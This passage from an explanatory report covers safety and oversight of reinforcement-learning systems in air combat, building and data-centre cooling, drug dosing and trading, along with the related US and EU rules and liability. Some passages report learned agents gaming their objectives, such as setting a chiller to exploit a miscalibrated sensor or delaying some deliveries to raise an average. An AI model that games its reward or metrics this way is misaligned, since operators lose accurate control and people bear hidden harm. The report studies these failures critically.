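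The flights tested agents from several developers, and the team changed an average of nearly 4,800 lines of flight-critical software per flight. As with the Indiana thermostat, the results therefore support the team's procedure more than any particular agent.

The conditions were also favourable. The weapons were simulated, and the opponent was a colleague following the same safety rules. An enemy would look for manoeuvres that confuse the agent, and might jam its sensors. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft would have no pilot aboard to take over, and the X-62A's record can't show how well an agent does without one. In 2024 the head of the Test Pilot School said there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

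### The US rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Breaking Defense quotes an official as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

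Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms take it outside the original approval. Later software changes also require tests to check that safety features still work.

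In air combat, whether a weapon needs the senior review depends largely on who selects the target. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets chosen by an operator, who may choose a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The software may still decide when to fire. An RL agent could therefore fly the whole dogfight and time its own shots without the review, as long as a person had picked the opponents and the weapon had no fully autonomous mode.

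A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new version seems to have been made public as of early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. CSIS wants the update to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles themselves. Just Security argues for clearer definitions without a complete overhaul. In July, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on separate rules in Congress, which need more than a panel's approval to become law.

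### Is there time to intervene?

Kendall argued in 2023 that a person can supervise an AI in combat but can't usefully intervene: "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall said the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while an AI needs a microsecond. That exaggerates the difference, at least for Lockheed's 2020 agent, which acted every 0.02 seconds. This is still about ten times as fast as a person who reacts in 0.2 seconds.

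The Pentagon has made differing statements about human control of AI. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In the guidance, the Pentagon foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. Asked about it, an official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

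Supervision is harder than the X-62A's record might suggest. Two jets on a collision course, 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour, would meet in 1.1 seconds. The X-62A's safety pilots sat in the aircraft and had to watch for visible dangers, such as a jet that was too close. A drone's operator would have to notice that the agent was attacking the wrong aircraft and send a command over a radio link that an enemy may be jamming. DARPA's concept also has the pilot managing the wider battle while the AI dogfights, which leaves less attention for supervision. Researchers recorded pilots' physiological responses in specially equipped L-29 jets to see how far the pilots trust the AI in that role.

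Under the directive, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator probably couldn't do this in a head-on pass that lasts 1.4 seconds, so a person would have to exercise judgement earlier, when choosing the target, the area and the time limit. An argument for judging closer to the moment of firing is that a target may turn out to be something else once the attack has begun. Ramos (2026) makes the case for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. The directive partly allows for changes during an attack. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator, but the software has to recognise that it has reached those limits.

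## Which technical safeguards keep a learned policy within bounds?

Engineers can penalize bad actions in the reward, which influences what the agent learns. They can also block the policy from taking those actions, which still works if the agent has learned the wrong thing. Working systems often do both.

### A price or a prohibition

Suppose an agent runs a factory machine and earns one point per unit. Running the machine harder yields 40 extra units a day but breaks a temperature limit twice. With a penalty of 10 points per breach, the agent still gains 40 − 20 = 20 points a day, so it runs the machine harder. At 25 points per breach, it would lose 10 points a day, so it stops. The designers have to guess that the penalty must be above 20 points. If a new product later raises the gain to 60 units, a penalty of 25 is too low and the breaches return.

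A hard limit doesn't depend on guessing the right penalty. If software outside the policy caps the machine's speed, the agent can't exceed the cap, however much reward it would get for doing so. But the limit has to be set correctly, and it protects only what it covers. Even with a 17 °C minimum in the Indiana house, a standard comfort formula predicted that about 14% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperatures under RL, more than the 10% practitioners usually accept.

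Even a large penalty can fail to keep a policy within bounds. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a cooling agent in a mock office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where heated mannequins stood in for workers. The agent lost 2.5 points per step for each degree outside the comfort range, and usually at most 0.25 for energy use. On a hot day the room became too warm, but the agent didn't lower the water temperature, and a separate safety program overrode it after an hour. The researchers suspect, among other things, that the training data included too little hot weather. A penalty affects the policy only during training, so it gives little protection in situations the training didn't cover.

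The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that first imitated the existing control method and then had its actions corrected before they took effect. This system had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties.

### Limiting the average

Constrained RL lets designers set a limit on harm instead of a price. The agent looks for the policy that achieves

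maximum E[r₁ + γr₂ + …], subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c is a separate cost, such as 1 for each breach, and d is the maximum cost allowed. E is the average over many runs.

A common way to solve this is the Lagrangian, or multiplier, method, which adjusts the price of a breach automatically:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

λ is the price, C is the measured cost and η sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose the machine's limit is an average of one breach a day, λ starts at 12 and η is 5. Leaving out discounting, pushing gains 40 − 24 = 16 points, so the agent pushes and causes two breaches. That is one too many, so λ rises to 17. Pushing still gains 6 points, and λ rises to 22. Now pushing loses 4 points, so the agent stops. With no breaches, λ falls back to 17 and the agent pushes again.

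From then on, the agent pushes the machine every second day. This averages one breach a day, which is exactly the limit, but half the days have two. The same average would also allow 99 days without a breach and one day with 100. Constrained RL is therefore better suited to limiting damage that accumulates, such as wear on a machine, than to preventing events that must never happen.

### Blocking an action before it takes effect

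Action masking removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. Alternatively, a separate checker can replace an unsafe choice after the policy makes it, either with an action known to be safe or with the nearest permitted one. If a valve may open no further than 60% and the policy outputs 80%, the nearest permitted action is 60%.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared these approaches on benchmark tasks, and substitution performed best. Moving to the nearest permitted action leaves the system at the edge of the safe range, where a small numerical error can make the action unsafe.

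Researchers often call such a checker a shield. In 2017, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed generating shields automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*). A rule might require valve B to stay shut until pump A is running. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, says that shields can make safety provable. However, the proof covers a model of the system, so it may not hold if a real pump takes longer to start than the modelled one.

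Limits on the action itself need no such model, because software can check a number against a cap. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system in which a valve can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. Like the permitted range for Nasdaq's order timer, this limits the harm from a single bad decision. It also delays large changes that are needed, so opening a valve from 20% to 100% takes 40 minutes even if the room is already too hot.

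### Staying close to the records

Conservative offline learning discourages actions that are rare in the records, much as RL-DITR's training penalised departures from doctors' doses. For the hotel, the penalty is proportional to

((a − a₀) / 0.10)²

where a is the new policy's valve position and a₀ is the position that the existing policy would choose. A difference three times as large therefore costs nine times as much. When Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of records without this and other corrections, the new policy drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing one.

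Keeping a learned policy close to earlier behaviour works as a safeguard only if that behaviour was acceptable and conditions are still similar. If the earlier controller let rooms overheat, an agent that stays close to it will probably let them overheat too. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most offline methods stay too close to their data.

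Zhan and colleagues' own method allows the policy more freedom by building physics into the agent's model of the server room. The model has to satisfy time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the underlying laws of physics are the same if time runs backwards. The policy may depart further from the records where the model's predictions remain consistent with that principle. In a commercial data centre, the policy controlled the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units. They report that it saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy over 2,000 hours of experiments, with no breach of the safety or operating limits.

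### A cooling plant with 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of these safeguards in use. It describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at two cooling plants, one serving several university buildings and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

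The agent chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The software generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and later sensor readings for each combination.

The software rejected a combination unless

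μ + σ ≤ u

for every sensor limit. μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and u is the limit. Suppose the water may not exceed 45 °F (about 7 °C) and the average prediction is 44 °F. If σ is 0.4, the total is 44.4 and the action passes. If σ is 1.5, the total is 45.5 and the software rejects it. From the remaining actions, the agent usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explored, but only among actions that had passed.

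The action limits were certain to hold, but whether the sensor limits held depended on the predictions. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an action that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. The networks were trained on the same data, so they could make similar wrong predictions, and the small σ would then make those predictions look safe.

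Faulty sensors could also mislead the software. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the shared reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, but if the shared sensor was reading low, the water was warmer than the limit.

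Trane's rule-based controller took over as the fallback if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the agent off, much as safety pilots could on the X-62A, and Trane then had to restart the agent by hand. The agent sometimes found no permitted action because the limits contradicted one another. The building managers had never had to write their limits down so exactly, and correcting the list took a lot of work with Trane.

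Each three-month switchback test alternated daily between RL and the rule-based controller. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. RL saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. The safeguards did not prevent every breach, but RL met the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did.

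The savings were larger in cool weather and when demand was low. The trials took place between seasons, so savings over a full year with a hot summer might have been smaller. But Trane's controller had been improved beforehand, which made it harder to beat than a typical one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the work as two field experiments, not as evidence of lasting, widespread use.

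### Field tests since 2024

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a longer deployment, in which an agent trained in a simulator has directly set the airflow at one of the company's data-centre regions since 2021. Meta reports that the supply fans used 20% less energy, water use fell by 4% and temperatures stayed within specification. It was also extending the method to other existing data centres. The account doesn't explain how Meta estimated what the old controller would have used, so the savings are harder to assess than those from the trials with Trane.

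*Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) compared RL with an ordinary controller and a modern set of conventional rules at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Relative to the ordinary controller, the rules cut heating and cooling energy by 45% and RL cut it by 66%. In a calibrated simulation of a whole year, the savings were 42% and 54%. Most of the saving was therefore available without RL, although RL used 21% less energy than the modern rules in the annual simulation.

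RL can also improve comfort instead of saving energy. *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (2024) reports that, in a two-month cooling trial, RL controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller, with no increase in energy use.

In the Berkeley office, Guo and colleagues estimated that the RL agent saved 16.8% on mild days, based on seven days under its control. The agent saved energy largely by letting in cool outdoor air. On hot days, when that didn't work, it had almost no advantage.

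The hotel system is at an earlier stage and has run in shadow mode on 104 cooling units since September 2026. Ali and colleagues say they have not yet established any effect on comfort or energy in a real building.

### Do safe methods stay safe outside training?

The Berkeley agent failed in weather that its training had barely covered. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) looked for the same weakness in eight constrained RL methods, using simulated patients with diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others of the same age group and diabetes type. The targets were blood sugar in range more than 80% of the time and a risk score below 5.

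Seven of the eight methods met both targets on average for the training patients, but all seven missed both for the new patients. Their time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, and their risk scores rose to 5.7–6.6. The eighth method did badly on both groups. Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and a more varied training group might narrow the gap, but the results show that a policy that meets a limit in training may not meet it elsewhere.

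Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that forecasts each patient's blood sugar over the next two hours and discourages doses that lead to a dangerous level. In simulated patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised one method's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93%. In those without a pump, time in range improved under all eight methods, but blood sugar became more variable under three.

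The shield's mathematical guarantee depends on the accuracy of its forecast. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the forecast never overestimates blood sugar by more than 10 mg/dL in the next two hours. If the shield blocks every dose with a forecast below 80 mg/dL, there is at least a 95% chance that blood sugar stays at 70 or above during that time. But if errors in separate two-hour periods were independent, the chance of at least one larger overestimate in a day would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

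The tested version was also weaker than the one in the proof. It made risky doses less likely but did not rule them out. It paused its forecasts when blood sugar was between 60 and 80, to avoid overreacting to small errors. Below 60, a fixed rule blocked insulin and gave carbohydrate. An unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the forecasts wrong.

A simple checker with fixed thresholds often did worse than no checker, because its insulin corrections overshot and the food given to treat the resulting low blood sugar pushed levels up again. Engineers therefore need to test the policy and its safeguards together.

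Changing the number of agents can also cause failures. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) used three simulated agents to train several methods designed for safety, then added more agents and obstacles to the same space. Only the paper's own method stayed safe.

### Monitoring, rollback and retraining

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, recommends a staged release much like Micron's. The policy moves from simulation to a small physical test system, then to shadow mode, and then to supervised control of non-critical equipment. Conditions can still change after the last stage.

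Monitoring should start with the policy's inputs. In the trials with Trane, temperature sensors drifted for months, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. At the hotel, shadow mode revealed that the fans in some units were off 23% of the time, although the training data had shown them as always on. An alarm can hand control to the fallback when live readings fall too far outside the range in the training data. It will miss a new combination of readings if each one is within its normal range.

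Operators also need to track results separately from the reward. Ali and colleagues found that a bonus for using less energy than a target would reward keeping a valve closed while the room became uncomfortable, so they removed the bonus. A dashboard that showed only the reward would have hidden this failure. Their system estimates savings with a separate model of how much energy the building would have used under its old controller. Even with that model, they calculate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving would take about four months.

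The override rate is a faster signal. If a checker that normally changes 1% of a policy's actions starts changing 10%, the policy or its surroundings have probably changed. The rate is useful only if the log records what the equipment actually did. In tests of the hotel software, 78 of 104 units were labelled as active while the system was sending them no commands.

The hotel software can also automatically take control away from the learned policy. A unit can leave shadow mode after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it goes back if the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between the thresholds stops units from switching back and forth, but a unit that has left shadow mode would stay out even if it had violations half the time. Drug dosing would need much stricter thresholds.

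Rollback means returning to an earlier policy, which at the hotel requires only copying a file. This changes only the software, so a room that has overheated for an hour will still be hot. The earlier policy may also be unsuited to new equipment. The conventional fallback has to be able to take over partway through, as it would with a half-finished share order.

A retrained policy should be tested as a new release, because the old version's good results don't show that the new one works. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day and found that some predicted energy use well without taking the agent's actions into account, because the old controller had rarely varied its settings. Ordinary accuracy scores could miss this serious fault, so the engineers wrote tests based on known physical relationships, such as how energy use should change when a second chiller starts. The combined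 score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

The hotel's software is designed to retrain every night at 2 a.m. and score each candidate policy on Sunday data held back from training. Those scores can show that a new policy is close to the old one and that its value estimates are plausible, but they can't show that it saves energy.

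## Who has to oversee these systems, and what do the rules require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law specifically for reinforcement learning. The duty to supervise depends on what the software does, so the requirements are strict for software that recommends insulin doses, but there may be almost none for a factory scheduler that runs by itself.

### Too fast to check, or too unfamiliar to judge

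Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that RL is hard for humans to oversee in the usual way. Most AI in use at the time supported decisions that a particular person, such as a doctor or stockbroker, was already making, so that person could approve each one. RL can instead take over a whole process. In their example, a system that adjusts a building's energy use makes so many small decisions that nobody could usefully review them, even afterwards. If it also keeps learning, its behaviour may change faster than its supervisors can follow.

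The speed problem is more serious for some systems than for others. The cooling agent in the trials with Trane made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which engineers working in shifts could have read. Nasdaq's order timer makes one every 30 seconds for each of 6,257 stocks and funds, or about 4.9 million in a trading day of six and a half hours. It would take 170 people eight hours to spend one second on each decision.

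When decisions are slower, doctors have time to review a system's advice but may still be unable to judge it. If an insulin-dosing system recommends 14 units and the doctor would have given 10, the doctor can think about it for ten minutes and still not know which is better. A trial showing how patients do when doctors follow the unexpected advice therefore helps more than extra time for review.

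Whittlestone and colleagues suggest three alternatives to approving every decision: reviewing decisions later, monitoring the system and stepping in, or limiting what it can do. They leave open whether an automatic shutdown at some threshold would be enough. The answer depends on whether the threshold measures the harm, as a temperature alarm does for an overheated room. A cap on Nasdaq's waiting time would not detect that some investors are getting slightly worse prices.

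They also warn that better simulators could reduce oversight. A company could train an agent privately and release it only when it was finished, so the public would see fewer early failures.

### Four choices made before training

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the risk to four design choices: how far ahead the agent plans, what it is rewarded for, what information it gets, and whether it learns alongside other agents.

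The planning horizon can decide whether a factory cleans its machines. Suppose cleaning costs 30 units of output now and saves 5 units in each of the next ten shifts. With a discount factor of 0.9 per shift, the saving is worth

5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) = 29.3 units

so the agent doesn't clean. With a factor of 0.95, the saving is worth 38.1 units and it does. A longer horizon isn't always better, though. Gilbert and colleagues describe a driverless car that plans so far ahead that it crawls along to save fuel, which could provoke other drivers.

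A badly chosen reward leads to the failures described in earlier sections, such as when the chip-plant agent improved its average by making some deliveries later. Gilbert and colleagues recommend removing one part of the reward at a time and observing how the policy changes. This can show that a minor part causes most of the behaviour, but the designers still have to decide which behaviour they want.

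Leaving out information makes learning easier but can shift risk to other people. Training a car to keep a fixed distance from everyone is much simpler than training it to watch pedestrians' eyes for signs that they are about to cross. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) points out that a car whose sensors cover only the road surface leaves pedestrians to deal with the danger. In a factory, a scheduler with no staffing data might send six urgent lots to an area where only one person is on duty.

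When several agents learn together, each changes the conditions for the others. Gilbert and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and share values briefly fell by about a trillion dollars. Those algorithms are not known to have used RL, so the crash is evidence about fast automated trading in general. Many of the paper's other examples are hypothetical. The four choices are useful as a checklist, but the paper doesn't establish how often each causes harm.

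### The Reward Report

The same group proposed that designers record these choices in a Reward Report, a document they update for as long as the system runs. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with model cards, which describe a trained model at one point in time. A Reward Report ends with a log of what the designers changed and why. It also lists "oversight metrics", results that people monitor but that are not part of the reward.

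A short version for an imaginary chip plant might look like this:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Plant 2 scheduling team; in use since 3 March; contact the duty engineer |
| Optimisation intent | Raise output at bottleneck machines over the next 24 hours. Reward: wafers finished, minus 5 for each lot that exceeds its waiting limit. Monitored separately: lateness for each customer, staff overrides |
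| Institutional interface | Affects machine operators, maintenance staff and customers. The shift leader can restore the engineers' settings, and operators can ask for a review |
| Implementation | Sets six priority weights per machine each shift, changing each by at most 10%. Has no staffing data |
| Evaluation | Eight weeks in shadow mode, then alternate shifts against the engineers' weights |
| System maintenance | Review every three months, or immediately if more than 2% of lots exceed their limits in a week. Changelog: on 14 May, found that small customers' orders were two days late on average; on 20 May, added a lateness penalty and began a new test |

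The May entries may matter most, because a new engineer who saw only the current formula might remove the lateness penalty to raise output, without knowing what happened before the team added it.

No organisation is publicly known to keep a Reward Report for an RL system in operation. The proposers wrote examples themselves, including one for the game-playing system MuZero and one for a hypothetical traffic controller. The closest case to adoption is a report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, which they wrote in contact with the chatbot's designers. The project's website, Reward Reports, lists no adopters. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* teaches the format, but one of the proposers, Nathan Lambert, worked at Hugging Face.

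### How the EU AI Act sorts the four fields

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Annex III covers areas such as workforce management, credit checks and critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

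| Use of RL | Status under the Act | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling machines or elevators | Usually not high-risk, unless a failure would endanger people or property | – |
| Assigning work to people | High-risk if based on individual behaviour or personal traits | 2 December 2027 |
| Trading | Not in Annex III | – |
| Drug dosing | High-risk if the device needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
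| Exclusively military use | Outside the Act | – |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of a safety component. Software used only to improve performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An elevator dispatcher that only shortens waits is therefore probably not high-risk, because separate equipment prevents dangerous movements. The amendment also moved most AI requirements for machinery out of the Act. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

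Ride-hailing is harder to classify. Lyft's formula assigns values to places and times, so a European service using it might not count as high-risk, but one that gave better trips to drivers who rarely refuse requests probably would. A separate EU directive on platform work, due to become national law by 2 December 2026, requires each platform to evaluate at least every two years how automated decisions affect the people who work through the platform.

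Trading firms still have to follow the financial rules on testing, order limits and kill switches. The military exclusion covers private contractors as well as armed forces, but it ends if someone puts the system to civilian use.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), which considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues that the delay mainly gives the EU more time. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE objects in *AI omnibus* (2026) that medical devices remain under both the AI Act and the device rules. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where it will reduce that overlap.

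Companies that provide or use AI, including ordinary systems, must already take measures to help their staff understand it, though they needn't guarantee any level of knowledge. For a typical factory scheduler, that may be all the Act requires.

### What counts as oversight, and as a new system

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, reject their output and stop them. It also covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's autonomy, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may supervise, so a hospital could give a qualified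 doctor too many to check.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is generally a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Learning that stays within an already assessed plan is not a substantial modification. But if the developers of a system that recommends insulin doses added a reward for sending patients home sooner, they would probably need a new assessment, because the agent would be pursuing a different goal.

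If a hospital made that change itself, it would take on the provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The original provider would then have to share technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system, but the exemption would not help the maker of an insulin adviser that is already high-risk.

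The delay also creates a long exemption for older designs. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a dosing system before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The Act treats a significant change much like a substantial modification, so a policy that learns as planned might change a great deal and stay exempt. The device rules would still apply. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

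### Sector regulators in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The FDA oversees medical devices, the SEC oversees exchanges and brokers, and the Pentagon sets its own policy on autonomous weapons. Oversight of trading is similar in Europe, which also relies mainly on financial regulators.

A sector regulator can set much more specific limits than a general law can. The SEC approved Nasdaq waiting times specified to a fraction of a millisecond, whereas the AI Act requires "effective" oversight of many kinds of system. But the American approach leaves out software outside regulated fields. No federal agency has to approve the reward in a factory scheduler or a ride-hailing formula before a company uses it. Laws on workplace safety, discrimination and competition still apply, but they are usually enforced only once someone has reason to suspect a violation.

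### Small losses for many people

If a new matching policy made each of a million weekly riders wait 30 seconds longer, together they would lose about 8,300 hours a week. But no single rider would lose enough to complain, and few would know the policy had changed. The AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents would not apply, because they cover events such as deaths, serious damage and breaches of fundamental rights.

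Whittlestone and colleagues warn that a reward can match exactly what its designers want and still harm other people. In this example, the company might accept the longer waits because drivers complete more trips. Switchback tests, which some ride-hailing companies already run, could measure the loss. A regulator could ask for the results by neighbourhood and by group of drivers without needing to understand the neural network.

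Harm that arises between companies is harder to supervise. Two trading agents could each obey every limit and still learn to keep their orders small, at other investors' expense. Gilbert and colleagues want designers of such systems to show beforehand that losses cannot spread, but they admit that current theory cannot provide the necessary analysis. The AI Act excludes military planning software, and the Pentagon's directive governs weapon systems, so neither requires anyone to check whether a faulty battle simulation has influenced what an army buys.

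### Who is liable?

There seems to be no public court ruling on harm caused by an RL system in any of the four fields. The possible defendants are the developer, the organisation using the system and the person supervising it.

Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Under negligence, a claimant must show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. One test that American courts have used compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent:

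B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If a dose cap costs $20,000 and would prevent a 10% chance of a $1 million injury, leaving it out looks negligent. With RL, P is difficult to establish because developers can say they did not expect the agent to learn the harmful behaviour.

Gilbert and colleagues want Reward Reports to make such harms easier to foresee, so that courts can hold designers responsible. But companies then have a reason not to write these reports, because a list of known failures could become evidence against them. Companies will therefore probably be least willing to write them voluntarily in the cases where they would most help injured people.

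Europe's new Product Liability Directive may reduce that problem. It covers software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and courts must consider the effects of continued learning when they decide whether a product is defective. They can presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. The directive covers injuries, such as harm to a patient from a dose, and certain damage to property and data. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a driver's lower earnings under a new matching policy.

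A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how responsibility can fall on the person supervising an automated system. A test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The software is not known to have used RL, but the driver's job was similar to supervising a learned policy that rarely fails.

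Employers usually have to pay for harm that employees cause through carelessness at work, so a doctor or shift leader may not have to pay all the damages, but they could still lose their job or face criminal charges. If a hospital requires one doctor to approve 120 recommendations a day, the doctor's signature on a bad dose is weak evidence of individual carelessness. A court would also need to know how much time the doctor had, what the screen showed and whether the hospital had tested people's ability to catch such an error.
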